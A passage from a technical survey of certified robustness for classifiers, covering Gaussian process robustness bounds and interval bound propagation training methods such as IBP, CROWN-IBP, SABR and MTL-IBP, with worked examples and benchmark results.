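Patanè and colleagues tested the method on four datasets. One was artificial, with two inputs. Another was a collection of emails labelled as spam or not, which they reduced from 57 features to 11. The other two were images shrunk to 14 × 14 pixels: threes against eights from MNIST, and T-shirts against shirts from Fashion-MNIST. They trained the models for the artificial and image data on 1,000 points each. Test accuracy ranged from about 90% for the clothing to 98% for the digits and the artificial data. For the images,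 they varied only pixels chosen by SIFT, an algorithm that finds distinctive spots in a picture. Unless stated otherwise, the search ran to a tolerance of 0.01.

They first took one test point from each dataset and enlarged the box around it. The search found adversarial examples in all four cases. A gradient-based attack designed for Gaussian processes missed them on the artificial data and the digit, and on the shirt it underestimated how much the probability could change. The attack relies on a linear approximation of the model, and near the artificial point the gradient leads away from the decision boundary. The attack worked well on the email, where the model is nearly linear. In the earlier tests by Blaas and colleagues, it also failed on two digits, even at a radius of 1, which allows the selected pixels to take any value.

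Four chosen points are enough to prove that this attack can miss adversarial examples, since the search found the ones it missed. They are little evidence of how often this happens, and the comparison did not include an iterative attack such as PGD.

In a second experiment, Blaas and colleagues measured the spread, which is the upper bound on the maximum probability minus the lower bound on the minimum, for 50 random test points per dataset at a radius of 0.1. Models trained with EP had a smaller spread than those trained with the Laplace approximation on every dataset. They also measured how far each approximation was from Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, a slow sampling method they used as the reference.

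| Data | Laplace, distance from reference | EP, distance from reference | Advantage of EP in spread |
|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial | 1.04 | 0.14 | about fivefold |
| Email | 0.35 | 0.32 | smallest |
| Digits 3 and 8 | 0.52 | 0.32 | about fivefold |

The spread also fell as the number of steps used to fit the kernel's constants rose from 10 to 100. Both papers conclude that a more accurate posterior makes the model more robust. The results are consistent with this, but they cover only three datasets, and the two approximations can lead to different kernel constants, which would also affect the spread. The spread also doesn't measure whether the decision is stable. A model that always predicts 0.5 has a spread of zero, while one whose probability varies between 0.7 and 0.99 has a spread of 0.29 and never changes class.

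Sparse approximations make large training sets practical by summarising them with a smaller set of inducing points. Patanè and colleagues compared three of these methods, FIC, DTC and VAR, on the digits and the clothing, using 250 to 7,500 training points, 100 to 500 inducing points and a radius of 0.15. More training points generally reduced the spread for FIC and VAR. With DTC, the spread grew slightly on the digits and stayed about the same on the clothing. VAR became numerically unstable beyond 2,500 training points, and the correction for this made it less robust. The number of inducing points had little effect on the spread, so using fewer can reduce the computation needed for the bounds, which depends on the inducing points and not on the full training set.

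The same bounds can show which inputs push a prediction up or down. To measure the influence of one input, Patanè and colleagues raise it over a short interval, lower it over another, and compare the extreme probabilities. On the artificial data, LIME, which explains predictions with local linear fits, gave the wrong direction for both inputs. Their measure gave the same directions as LIME for small intervals but the correct overall direction for an interval of length 2. In one of Blaas and colleagues' examples, the measure marked a patch to the left of a three that would turn it into an eight. Whitening the patch lowered the probability of a three from 0.58 to 0.40.

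The image certificates all cover changes to only a few pixels. Even a perfect result for ten pixels does not cover changes to the other 186, so these experiments show that the bounds work but do not show that Gaussian process classifiers are robust to ordinary image perturbations.

### A guarantee about sampled functions

The bounds above concern a single function, the averaged probability. Cardelli and colleagues instead bound the probability that a function drawn from the posterior changes by more than δ somewhere in the box. Checking each input separately is not enough for this. In their example, the process is safe at each of ten points independently with probability 0.85, so it is safe at all ten with probability 0.85¹⁰, or about 0.197.

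Their bound starts from δ and subtracts the largest change in the mean over the box. It then subtracts an upper bound on the expected maximum of the remaining random part, which comes from a result called Dudley's entropy integral. If the margin η that is left is positive, the probability of a change larger than δ is at most

exp(−η²/(2ξ)),

where ξ is the largest variance of the difference between the function's values at the test point and at another point of the box. With ξ = 0.01, a margin of 0.3 gives a probability of at most 0.011, and a margin of 0.2 gives 0.135. The expected maximum grows with the number of dimensions, and once it uses up the margin the theorem gives no bound. The bounds on the mean and variance still do part of the work, since they supply the largest change in the mean and ξ.

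Neither guarantee implies the other. Individual functions can vary a great deal while their average stays on one side of 1/2, and a stable decision is then weak evidence about the unknown function behind the data. A user who will deploy the averaged classifier needs the bound on the decision, while someone who wants to know whether the underlying quantity could change sharply needs the probability over functions and also has to trust the prior.

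Cardelli and colleagues tried their method on three MNIST images, changing one small patch at a time. They treated classification as regression and used a kernel that corresponds to an infinitely wide ReLU network. The patches that were most robust at a radius of 0.05 were not always the most robust at 0.15. They also measured the ratio of the highest variance near an image to the variance at the image itself. This ratio rose with more training data, which should help defences that reject uncertain inputs, but fell as the corresponding network became deeper. Three images give at most a hint about why such defences have had mixed results.

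### Deep kernels and other later work

A deep kernel passes each input through a neural network and then applies an ordinary kernel to the network's outputs. In *Promises of Deep Kernel Learning for Control Synthesis*, Reed, Laurenti and Lahijanian (2023) extended the bounds to these models. They bound the network's outputs with linear functions of the input, enclose the result in a box, and apply the earlier mean and variance bounds to that box. The extra box introduces the wrapping effect. The method solves one quadratic programme and three linear programmes per region.

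They wanted to control systems with unknown dynamics. They divide the system's states into regions, bound the probability of moving between regions under each action, and compute a strategy that is safe for every probability within the bounds. The largest test system had five dimensions. Bounding the class probabilities above requires only bounds on the mean and variance, so the same two stages would also work for a deep kernel classifier. The control guarantee assumes that the true dynamics are a sample from the model's prior, and Reed and colleagues warn that a badly trained network can make the kernel underestimate the uncertainty.

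*Robustness Bounds on the Successful Adversarial Examples* (Maeshima and Otsuka, 2024) avoids both the search and the optimisation. Its classifier draws a value from the predictive distribution and takes the sign as the label. The paper bounds the probability of a wrong label near a training point using only that point and the closest training point with the opposite label. The bound is quick to compute and works with very large inputs, but it assumes that the other training points together change the predicted mean by at most some ε, which here is a prediction error, not a perturbation radius.

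Maeshima and Otsuka tested the bound with ε = 0 on pairs of ImageNet classes. They moved each image, which had 150,528 inputs, a distance of 10 towards its nearest neighbour in the other class. The bound held for 98.98% to 99.99% of the images, depending on the kernel's constants, so in the worst setting it failed for roughly 460 of 45,000. They take the high rate as support for using the bound in practice. The bound may be a good estimate of vulnerability, but a certificate has to hold every time, and the test tried only one direction per image.

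Sabanayagam, Tsuchida and colleagues (2025), in *Generalization Certificates for Adversarially Robust Bayesian Linear Regression*, bound the average loss on new data when an attacker may move every input by a Euclidean distance of up to δ. For a linear prediction θ·x, the attacker's best move raises the squared error from (y − θ·x)² to (|y − θ·x| + δ‖θ‖)², where ‖θ‖ is the length of the weight vector. This closed form makes the worst case easy to include in training and in the guarantee. The certificate covers average performance over the data distribution, so it can hold even if an attacker can greatly change the prediction at a particular input.

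## An image classifier trained with interval bounds, 2018

Interval bounds on a neural network can cover every pixel of an image at once in about the time it takes to run the network twice, whereas bounding a Gaussian process classifier over ten pixels could take minutes. In 2018 two groups used this speed to compute bounds at every step of training. Mirman, Gehr and Vechev (2018), in *Differentiable Abstract Interpretation for Provably Robust Neural Networks*, trained large networks with several kinds of bounds, including plain intervals, some more precise and others faster. Gowal and colleagues used intervals alone and beat most of the published results from more elaborate bounds. They acknowledge that their bounds are the same as the intervals of Mirman and colleagues, and that the difference is in the training.

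### Passing a box through a layer

A feed-forward ReLU network computes its scores one layer at a time. It starts from the image z₀ = x, and layer k computes

z_k = ReLU(W_k z_(k−1) + b_k),

where the matrix W_k holds the weights and the vector b_k the added constants. The last layer leaves out the ReLU, and its outputs are the class scores. Convolutional layers, which apply the same small filter at every position in an image, also have this form. Most entries of their weight matrices are zero.

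To bound Wz + b over a box [z^L, z^U], it helps to describe the box by its centre and radius:

μ = (z^L + z^U)/2 and r = (z^U − z^L)/2.

Each coordinate of a point in the box is z_j = μ_j + s_j r_j for some s_j between −1 and 1. Output i of the layer is therefore its value at the centre plus the sum of W_ij r_j s_j over j. That sum is largest when every s_j has the same sign as W_ij, and it then equals the sum of |W_ij| r_j. So the new centre and radius are

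μ′ = Wμ + b and r′ = |W| r,

where |W| contains the absolute values of the weights. For example, if the inputs lie in [0, 2] and [1, 3], the centre is (1, 2) and the radius is (1, 1). A neuron with weights 2 and −1 then has centre 2 × 1 − 2 = 0 and radius 2 + 1 = 3, so its value lies in [−3, 3]. This is the exact range, because each input occurs only once.

Applying ReLU to the endpoints μ′ − r′ and μ′ + r′ then gives [0, 3]. Other increasing functions, such as the hyperbolic tangent, work the same way.

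Representing each interval by its centre and radius takes two matrix products per layer, one for the centre and one for the radius. Using endpoints would take four, because positive and negative weights are multiplied by opposite endpoints of the input interval. Gowal and colleagues timed one epoch (a pass through the training data) for a small network on MNIST. Ordinary training took 1.5 seconds, training with interval bounds took 3.5 seconds, and adversarial training with seven attack steps took 8.5 seconds. A method by Eric Wong and colleagues, which uses tighter linear bounds, took two minutes.

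### What two neurons lose

The bounds for each neuron in a layer are exact given the box before it, but the next layer needs to know which values can occur together. Consider

f(x₁, x₂) = ReLU(x₁ + x₂) + ReLU(x₁ − x₂) on [−1, 1]².

The ReLU inputs u = x₁ + x₂ and v = x₁ − x₂ both have centre 0 and radius 2, so IBP puts each in [−2, 2]. After the ReLU, each lies in [0, 2], and their sum lies in [0, 4].

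The true range of f is [0, 2]. f is at most |u| + |v|, which equals twice the larger of |x₁| and |x₂| and so never exceeds 2. f reaches 2 at the corner (1, 1) and 0 at the origin.

A value of 4 would require u = v = 2 and therefore x₁ = 2, which is outside the box. When u is 2, both inputs equal 1 and v is 0. IBP stores separate intervals for u and v, but not this connection between them. The possible pairs (u, v) form a diamond, and IBP replaces it with the surrounding square, which is the same wrapping effect as with the rotated square.

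A loose box can still lead to exact output bounds, depending on the weights that come next. If the second layer subtracted the two neurons instead of adding them, IBP would return [−2, 2], which is exact because the function reaches 2 at (1, 1) and −2 at (1, −1). The looseness doesn't affect this result because neither extreme needs both neurons to be large at once.

### Folding in the last layer

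The basic certificate compares the lower bound of the correct score with the upper bound of every other score. Suppose the two neurons above, h₁ and h₂, feed two scores:

A = h₁ + h₂ + 1 and B = h₁.

With h₁ and h₂ both in [0, 2], A lies in [1, 5] and B in [0, 2]. The intervals overlap, so these bounds don't certify class A. But B − A = −h₂ − 1, which is at most −1, so A is always higher. The separate bounds don't show this because they allow h₁ to be 2 in B and 0 in A.

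The remedy is to subtract the scores before bounding them. The last layer is linear, so the difference between the score of a wrong class y and that of the correct class t is also a linear function of the neurons before it, with weights w_y − w_t. Bounding that function directly skips the box around the scores. If r is the radius of the last hidden layer, the two methods add these amounts to the difference at the centre:

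| Method | Amount added |
|---|---|
| Bound each score, then subtract | (\|w_y\| + \|w_t\|) · r |
| Subtract, then bound | \|w_y − w_t\| · r |

The folded bound is never looser than bounding the scores separately, and it is tighter whenever some neuron with an uncertain value has weights of the same sign in both scores. In the example, the difference at the centre h₁ = h₂ = 1 is −2. Bounding the scores separately adds 3, which gives an upper bound of 1, while folding adds only 1, which gives −1. Folding doesn't recover the connection between h₁ and h₂, because that was lost before the ReLU.

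Gowal and colleagues measured how much folding the last layer helps during training. They trained each network ten times on MNIST with ε = 0.4 and reported verified error, the percentage of test images without a certificate. They folded the last layer in every final measurement, so any difference comes from training. Training with folding lowered the median verified error of a small network from 25.67% to 24.94%. For a network with about 28 times as many neurons, it fell only from 16.39% to 16.33%. Training the larger network apparently could produce weights for which folding hardly mattered.

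### A loss built from worst-case scores

A classifier usually learns by reducing the cross-entropy loss, which for scores z and correct class t is

ℓ(z) = log(1 + sum of e^(z_y − z_t) over all other classes y).

The loss is small when the correct score is well above the rest. To account for perturbations, Gowal and colleagues replace the scores with worst-case scores ẑ(ε), which combine the lower bound of the correct score with the upper bounds of the others. When the last layer is folded in, upper bounds on the differences z_y − z_t replace the differences in the formula.

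The loss grows with every difference, so ℓ(ẑ(ε)) is at least as large as the loss at any input in the box. Reducing it therefore lowers a guaranteed upper bound on the loss an attacker can cause. If ℓ(ẑ(ε)) falls below log 2, about 0.693, every difference must be negative, which certifies the image.

The full training loss mixes this with the ordinary one:

L = κ ℓ(z) + (1 − κ) ℓ(ẑ(ε)).

At the origin, score A above is 1 and score B is 0, so the ordinary loss is log(1 + e⁻¹) = 0.313. Without folding, the worst-case scores are 1 for A and 2 for B, which gives a worst-case loss of 1.313 and a mixed loss of 0.813 at κ = 1/2. With folding, the worst-case and mixed losses are both 0.313, equal to the true worst-case loss. Training without folding would therefore penalize the network for a weakness it does not have.

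The interval rules consist of matrix products, absolute values and ReLUs, so software can compute how the bounds change with each weight, as it does for the ordinary scores. Gradient descent then adjusts the weights as usual.

Training starts as ordinary training, with κ = 1 and ε = 0. After a warm-up, κ falls steadily, usually to 1/2, while ε rises to its target. On MNIST, the warm-up takes the first 2,000 of 60,000 steps, and κ and ε change over the next 10,000. The target can be larger than the radius used in testing. Gowal and colleagues got their best MNIST network for a test radius of ε = 0.2 by training at ε = 0.4.

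Increasing ε gradually was essential. In the MNIST tests at ε = 0.4, no network trained without this gradual increase got above 11.35% accuracy. Exactly 11.35% of the test digits are ones, so these networks had probably learned to classify every image as a one. A network whose output is constant has perfectly tight bounds, and if it gives all ten classes equal scores, its worst-case loss is log 10, about 2.3, at any radius. A network that starts with very wide bounds has a much higher loss, which training can easily reduce by shrinking the weights towards a constant output.

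The choice of loss matters too. Mirman and colleagues had penalised each score difference separately with softplus, a smoothed version of ReLU. In the same tests, switching from softplus to cross-entropy lowered the small network's median verified error from 30.09% to 25.67% when neither version folded the last layer.

### Why training makes the bounds tight

The bounds are very loose at the start of training, as a rough calculation shows. ReLU layers with n inputs are commonly initialised with random weights of mean 0 and variance 2/n. If the weights are normally distributed, the absolute values of those into one neuron add up to about 1.13√n. With n = 100, this multiplies the radius by about 11. ReLU cuts an interval centred on zero in half, which leaves a factor of about 5.6 per layer, or about 180 after three layers. A typical perturbation keeps about the same size because its positive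 and negative contributions mostly cancel, but the radius rule uses absolute values, which cannot cancel.

Ordinary training does not discourage weights that rely on such cancellation. The two-neuron function shows the problem even where both ReLUs leave their inputs unchanged. For x₁ in [2, 4] and x₂ in [−1, 1], both neurons are positive and f is 2x₁, with range [4, 8]. IBP gives [2, 10] because it counts the uncertainty in x₂ twice, although x₂ cancels out. If the weights on x₂ were zero in both neurons, f would be 2·ReLU(x₁), which has the same values on this box, and IBP would return [4, 8]. The worst-case loss is lower for the second set of weights, while the ordinary loss is the same for both.

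Gowal and colleagues found weights of this kind in their trained networks. The filters in the first layer were extremely sparse, with most weights close to zero. They conclude that interval training strongly limits what a network of a given size can represent, so larger networks are often preferable. But larger networks begin with wider bounds, so ε must be increased more carefully.

They also tracked how the bounds changed as they trained a small network, with two inputs and three hidden layers of 100 neurons, on 13 points. They densely sampled the box around one point to approximate the true set of outputs, then drew the interval bounds around that set. The bounds were very loose before training and much tighter by step 800.

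Researchers disagreed about how reliable the procedure was. In *Scalable Verified Training for Provably Robust Image Classification*, the conference version of the work, Gowal, Dvijotham and colleagues (2019) call it fast and stable, and ten separate runs on MNIST gave consistent results. *Towards Stable and Efficient Training of Verifiably Robust Neural Networks* (2019) objects that training can be unstable because the bounds are so loose at the beginning. The two views are compatible, since the ten runs used a well-tuned schedule on an easy dataset. Gowal and colleagues suggested using tighter but slower bounds early in training, and later training methods adopted this idea.

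### Results against the earlier best

Gowal and colleagues computed their main verified errors with an exact solver, not with IBP. They gave the solver ten minutes per test image to determine whether the box contained a misclassified input. If it ran out of time, they tried a faster linear approximation, and if that failed too, they counted the image as an error. The table compares these verified errors with those from IBP alone, and with the lowest verified error at the same radius in their main list of earlier results. All entries are percentages of test images.

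| Data and radius | Clean error | Error under PGD | Verified error, solver | Verified error, IBP alone | Earlier best |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 0.1 | 1.06 | 2.11 | 2.23 | 2.92 | 3.67 |
| MNIST, 0.2 | 1.66 | 3.90 | 4.48 | 4.53 | 10.21 |
| MNIST, 0.3 | 1.66 | 6.12 | 8.05 | 8.21 | 19.32 |
| MNIST, 0.4 | 1.66 | 10.34 | 14.88 | 15.01 | – |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 29.84 | 45.09 | 49.98 | 55.88 | 46.11 |
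| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 50.51 | 65.23 | 67.96 | 68.44 | 78.22 |
| SVHN, 0.01 | 14.82 | 32.46 | 37.60 | 39.35 | 37.56 |

In most rows, IBP alone comes within a percentage point of the solver, so the loose intervals prevent few certifications on these networks. The gap is 1.75 points on SVHN and widest, at almost six points, on CIFAR-10 at 2/255. That is also the only setting where Wong and colleagues' tighter bounds gave a clearly better result. On SVHN, interval training only matched an earlier method.

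On MNIST, Mirman and colleagues had already reached a verified error of 3.4% at radius 0.1 and 18.0% at 0.3. They tested only 500 images, so the figure for 0.3 is uncertain by more than three points either way. Interval training cut the error at 0.3 by more than half, whether the earlier figure is taken as 18.0% or 19.32%. For CIFAR-10 at 8/255, Gowal and colleagues also list an earlier result of 73.33% at a slightly smaller radius, 7.65/255. That network's verified error at 8/255 could only be higher, so interval training improved on the best earlier method by 5 to 10 points.

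The solver explains part of the difference from some published results. Wong and colleagues had reported a verified error of 43.10% for MNIST at 0.3 without an exact solver. When Gowal and colleagues retrained with that method and applied the solver, they got 26.92%, more than three times the error of their interval-trained network. Network size explains only part of the remaining difference. On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, the small interval-trained network had a verified error of 72.93%, compared with 79.25% for Wong and colleagues' network of the same design. A larger design improved the result for interval training but raised Wong and colleagues' error to 83.43%.

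The 2018 manuscript and the 2019 conference paper report the same main results but differ on how the CIFAR-10 network was trained. One version of the manuscript describes 350 epochs on a single graphics processor. A later revision describes 3,200 epochs on 32 of Google's tensor processing units, and adds that the shorter training reaches 71.70% at 8/255 instead of 67.96%. The largest network also has 7 million weights in one version and 17 million in the other. The method's best result therefore took a great deal of computation, even though each step took little.

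The solver found no useful certificates for networks from ordinary or adversarial training. On MNIST at 0.3, PGD fooled an ordinarily trained network on 99.63% of the images, so there was almost no robustness to certify. It fooled an adversarially trained network on only 3.73%, compared with 6.12% for the interval-trained network. The adversarially trained network may well be the more robust of the two, but the solver could not prove anything useful about it within the time limit, whereas the interval-trained network had a proof of robustness for most images.

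### The cost in ordinary accuracy

Training for certificates at 0.3 on MNIST raised the clean error (the error on unaltered images) from 0.65% to 1.66%. On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, it raised the clean error from 16.66% to 50.51%, while adversarial training of a network from the same family gave 20.33%. At this size, the adversarially trained network was less robust to PGD than the interval-trained one, but the best published adversarially trained network had an error of 52.96% under a 20-step attack, compared with 60.1% for the interval-trained network.

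ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, was a much harder test. Gowal and colleagues shrank the images to 64 × 64 pixels and trained a network with 1.8 million neurons at a radius of 1/255. The exact solver was too slow for a network of this size, so they computed the certificates with IBP alone.

| Training on 64 × 64 ImageNet | Clean error | Error under PGD | Verified error |
|---|---|---|---|
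| Ordinary | 48.84 | 100.00 | – |
| Adversarial | 51.52 | 70.03 | – |
| Interval | 84.04 | 90.88 | 93.87 |

A verified error of 93.87% means that 6.13% of the images had a certificate. A classifier that always gives the same answer is perfectly robust but right on only 0.1% of the images, so 6.13% is well above the trivial level. The result was the first of its kind on ImageNet. Interval training also narrowed the possible range of the truly robust share to between 6.13% and 9.12%, the share that survived PGD. For the adversarially trained network, the range was 0 to 29.97%.

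## Interval-based training compared on CIFAR-10 and Tiny ImageNet

Networks trained with loose interval bounds can usually be certified on more inputs than networks trained with tighter bounds. Jovanović, Balunović and colleagues (2021), in *On the Paradox of Certified Training*, trained the same small convolutional network on MNIST with five kinds of bounds and certified each trained network at ε = 0.3 with the bounds used to train it. They measured tightness separately by certifying one ordinarily trained network at many radii and taking the area under the resulting curve, which is larger for tighter bounds.

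| Bounds | Tightness on a fixed network | Certified accuracy after training (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Intervals (IBP) | 0.73 | 86.8 |
| hBox | 1.76 | 83.7 |
| CROWN-IBP (R) | 2.15 | 75.4 |
| DeepZ | 3.00 | 69.8 |
| CROWN | 3.36 | 70.2 |

The four tighter methods use linear functions as well as intervals. They differ mainly in how they treat an unstable ReLU, one whose input interval contains zero. hBox falls back to an interval for such a ReLU, while DeepZ and CROWN use bounding lines. CROWN-IBP (R) bounds the hidden neurons with intervals and uses CROWN only for the final scores.

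The hBox result shows that the problem lies in the training. With the same weights, hBox certifies every image that IBP certifies, so the IBP-trained network would score at least 86.8% under hBox. Gradient descent on the hBox loss did not find weights this good and reached only 83.7%.

### Jumps and curves in the loss

Some tight bounds jump when a weight changes slightly. An example from Jovanović and colleagues has one input x in [−1, 1] and two identical neurons, h₁ = h₂ = ReLU(x + w), where w is a trainable constant. The difference h₂ − h₁ is always 0. For w just below 1, both ReLUs are unstable, so hBox puts each neuron in [0, 1 + w] and its lower bound on the difference is −1 − w, almost −2. At w = 1 the ReLUs become stable. hBox then treats both neurons as the same linear function, and its lower bound jumps to 0. With plain intervals, the lower bound reaches −2 at w = 1 without a jump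 and stays there for larger w.

Gradient descent follows the slope at the current weights. Below w = 1, the hBox bound −1 − w improves as w decreases, so gradient descent moves away from the much better value on the other side of w = 1. CROWN's bound also jumps, because CROWN switches between two lower lines depending on which end of the ReLU's input interval is farther from zero.

DeepZ's loss has no jumps, but it curves sharply as the weights change. DeepZ bounds an unstable ReLU with input interval [l, u] from above by a line of slope u/(u − l). Both l and u depend on earlier weights, so the bounds contain ratios that compound from layer to layer. Jovanović and colleagues measure this by moving the first layer's weights along a straight line and finding the highest power of the step length that can appear in the final bound. The power is 1 for intervals, which makes the bound piecewise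 linear, but it can reach 60,000 for DeepZ or CROWN with three weight layers of 100 neurons each.

Intervals gave the best result in five of six combinations of dataset and network. This alone doesn't prove the explanation, because the five methods differ in many ways, but a controlled test supports part of it. Jovanović and colleagues loosened the intervals before every ReLU. Widening each end by 1 gave a certified accuracy of 80.0%. They then varied the widening between 0 and 1 so that it jumped at regular steps, which makes the bounds tighter but discontinuous. With one jump per unit, accuracy rose to 81.8%, and with 1,000 jumps per unit it fell to 57.0%. The benefit of tighter bounds therefore outweighed the harm from a few jumps, but not from many. They also tried to repair the tight methods, but removing one defect often introduced another, and none of the repaired versions beat plain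 intervals.

### Propagation tightness

A smooth loss explains why interval training works, but not why it costs so much clean accuracy. Mao, Müller and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding Certified Training with Interval Bound Propagation*, looked for the reason in the weights. They define propagation tightness, τ, as the radius of the smallest box around the true outputs divided by the radius of the IBP box. If τ is 1, IBP is exact, and if τ is near 0, its bounds are almost useless. For a network with two weight matrices, no ReLUs and the same input radius ε in every coordinate, each output has

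τ = (|W₂W₁| ε) / (|W₂| |W₁| ε).

Contributions of opposite sign cancel in the numerator of τ but not in its denominator. In the earlier two-neuron example with both ReLUs active, the IBP interval was twice as wide as the true range, so τ is 1/2. For larger ReLU networks, Mao and colleagues compute τ on a box so small that no ReLU switches on or off.

IBP is exact on every box only if all paths from a given input to a given output change that output in the same direction. This is a severe restriction when no weight is zero. The sign of input j's effect on output i must then equal the sign of the weight from j to any hidden neuron times the sign of the weight from that neuron to i. So if two inputs both raise one output, they must either both raise or both lower any other output. With ten inputs and ten outputs, one row and one column of the sign table determine the rest, so only 19 of the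 100 signs are free.

Zero weights relax the condition by removing paths, which is consistent with the sparse filters that Gowal and colleagues found in their networks. Wide layers help for the same reason, since they can give each input its own neuron instead of mixing inputs.

At initialisation, the tightness τ is roughly √(π/(2n)) for a hidden layer of n neurons, or 0.056 for n = 500. It shrinks exponentially with depth, so interval training has to raise it. On a four-layer CIFAR-10 network at ε = 2/255, Mao and colleagues measured a tightness of 0.803 after interval training and 0.001 after adversarial training. Clean accuracy was 63.0% with interval training and 81.2% with adversarial training.

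They also varied the network's depth and width. The share of training images that IBP could certify rose with depth up to seven layers, then fell. Widening a seven-layer network kept raising this share, but by less each time. On test images at 2/255, doubling the width raised interval training's certified accuracy from 55.85% to 56.18%. Mao and colleagues describe width as beneficial in every setting, but in their table interval training's certified accuracy at 8/255 falls from 34.17% to 33.98%. The gains are small, and width does not remove the conflict between tightness and accuracy.

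### Losses that bound the worst case

CROWN-IBP, introduced in *Towards Stable and Efficient Training of Verifiably Robust Neural Networks*, combines two upper bounds on the amount by which a wrong class can outscore the correct one. The first, m_IBP, comes from intervals alone. The second, m_CROWN, uses intervals for the hidden neurons and bounding lines for the final scores. The loss uses their weighted average,

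(1 − β) m_IBP + β m_CROWN,

and β falls from 1 to 0 while the training radius grows. The tighter bound has the most influence early on, when intervals are at their loosest, and the smoother one takes over later. A weighted average of two sound bounds is also sound. CROWN-IBP (R), the variant in the table above, keeps β at 1 and so never switches to the smoother loss.

According to a footnote in the CROWN-IBP paper, which cites direct communication with Gowal and colleagues, their 2018 verified error of 68.44% on CIFAR-10 at 8/255, measured with IBP alone, required an additional adversarial loss during training. Without that loss, the verified error was 73.52%.

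In *Fast Certified Robust Training with Short Warmup* (2021), Shi, Wang and colleagues kept the pure interval loss and improved the start of training. Their initialisation stops the boxes from growing with depth. With normally distributed weights of standard deviation σ, a layer with n inputs and its ReLU together multiply the radius by about nσ/√(2π). Setting this factor to 1 gives σ = √(2π)/n. For n = 100, σ is 0.025 instead of the usual 0.141. The change does not affect τ, because scaling the weights scales the true box and the IBP box equally.

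Shi and colleagues added a regularisation term while ε grows, to keep the bounds from exploding and to balance active and inactive ReLUs. They also added batch normalisation before every ReLU, which rescales the neuron's inputs to a standard mean and spread. These changes shortened training and lowered the verified error, and later interval-based methods adopted them.

### Losses that only approximate it

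SABR, short for Small Adversarial Bounding Regions, passes only a small part of the perturbation box through the network. Müller, Eckert and colleagues (2022), in *Certified Training*, build the loss in three steps:

1. Run a PGD attack to find a damaging input in T.
2. Choose a ratio λ between 0 and 1, and move that input just far enough towards the original image for a box of radius λε around it to fit inside T.
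3. Compute the interval loss on the small box.

Suppose a pixel has brightness 0.5, ε is 0.1 and λ is 0.4. If the attack raises the pixel to 0.6, the centre moves back to 0.56 and the small box covers [0.52, 0.60]. With λ = 1, SABR is ordinary interval training, and as λ approaches 0 it becomes adversarial training.

A smaller box reduces the looseness more than proportionally. In trained networks, more ReLU inputs are negative than positive, and Müller and colleagues prove that under this kind of asymmetry the average radius after a ReLU grows faster than the radius before it. Mao and colleagues found that the tightness τ depends mainly on the size of the propagated box, λε, and much less on ε itself. On the four-layer network at ε = 2/255, SABR had a tightness of 0.182 and beat interval training in both clean accuracy (75.6% against 63.0%) and certified accuracy (57.7% against 51.3%). At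 ε = 8/255, its tightness was 0.950, close to interval training's 0.977, and their certified accuracies were almost equal, at 31.2% and 31.0%.

MTL-IBP mixes two complete losses instead of shrinking the box. De Palma, Bunel and colleagues (2023), in *Expressive Losses for Verified Robustness via Convex Combinations*, define it as

L = α L_IBP + (1 − α) L_adv,

where L_IBP is the interval loss on the whole of T and L_adv is the loss at the input that an attack found. The attack loss cannot exceed the true worst loss, and the interval loss cannot fall below it. The mixture can land on either side. If the attack loss is 0.4, the true worst loss 0.9 and the interval loss 6, then α = 0.01 gives 0.456 and α = 0.5 gives 3.2.

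De Palma and colleagues call a family of losses expressive if one parameter moves it continuously and monotonically from the attack loss to the interval loss. SABR meets this definition, as do two relatives of MTL-IBP that mix the score differences (CC-IBP) or the logarithms of the losses (Exp-IBP). In their experiments, bringing the loss closer to the true worst case did not necessarily give better networks. This makes sense if the interval term works mainly as a regulariser that makes the network easier to verify.

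An earlier method, IBP-R, used intervals explicitly for that purpose. In *IBP Regularization for Verified Adversarial Robustness via Branch-and-Bound*, De Palma, Bunel and colleagues (2022) trained networks on attacks from a box at least 1.6 times the required size and added a penalty for every unstable ReLU. For a ReLU with input interval [l, u], the penalty is −lu/2, the area of the triangle that linear verifiers use to bound it. IBP-R reached 61.97% verified accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 2/255.

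### Why the certificates are still sound

The pure interval loss and the CROWN-IBP loss are upper bounds on the worst loss in T. If training also mixes in the clean loss, as the 2018 recipe did, only the robust part is a bound. The losses used in SABR, MTL-IBP, its two relatives and IBP-R are not guaranteed to be upper bounds. SABR computes its bound over a small box inside T, so an input elsewhere in T may have a higher loss. The other losses depend partly on an attack that may have missed the worst input.

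None of this affects the validity of the certificates, because a verifier computes them separately after training. It takes the finished weights and bounds the scores over the whole of T around each test image, and its proof does not depend on how the weights were chosen. A poor training loss can still reduce the number of images that can be certified.

Networks trained with the approximate losses take more computation to certify, because plain intervals are too loose for them. Researchers instead use complete verifiers, which split each case until they decide it or run out of time. Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos (2026), in *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training*, retrained SABR with its published settings for CIFAR-10 at 2/255 and certified 46.29% of the images with CROWN, which does no splitting. Müller and colleagues had reported 62.84% with a complete verifier.

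### CTBench: one network and one verifier

Published results for these methods are hard to compare because they come from different training schedules, verifiers and amounts of tuning. Mao, Balauca and Vechev (2024), in *CTBENCH*, implemented the methods in one library, tuned them systematically and used each to train CNN7, a seven-layer convolutional network. They allowed a complete verifier up to 1,000 seconds per image. They also corrected batch normalisation errors in earlier code, such as changing the statistics more than once within a training step. The tests included CIFAR-10 and Tiny ImageNet, which has 100,000 training images of 64 × 64 pixels in 200 classes.

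Almost every method improved in CTBench, and the older ones often improved most. In the original papers, MTL-IBP's certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 10.39 percentage points higher than interval training's at radius 2/255 and 0.47 points higher at 8/255. In CTBench, these leads shrank to 8.42 and 0.13 points. Better losses therefore account for most of the progress at 2/255, but most of the apparent progress at 8/255 came from weak baselines.

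The methods also tend to fail on the same images. On MNIST at ε = 0.3, 452 of the 10,000 test images had no certificate for any of six networks. If the networks had failed independently, the expected number would have been about zero. Some images seem intrinsically hard to certify, and changing the loss does little to help.

### Comparing whole trade-offs

Each of these methods can trade clean accuracy for certified accuracy, so the result of comparing single networks depends on the trade-off each researcher chose. Kaulen and colleagues compared Pareto fronts instead. A network is on a method's front if no other network found for that method is at least as good on both measures and better on one.

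For each method on each benchmark, an automatic search over training settings ran three times, with 100 trials per run. The search used Gaussian processes to predict clean and certified accuracy from the settings and to choose promising settings to try next. Incomplete verifiers, which take little compute, estimated certified accuracy during the search. A complete verifier then checked the best networks, with a limit of 1,000 seconds per image.

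The table shows clean accuracy followed by certified accuracy, in percent, for the network that Kaulen and colleagues selected from each front to compare with CTBench.

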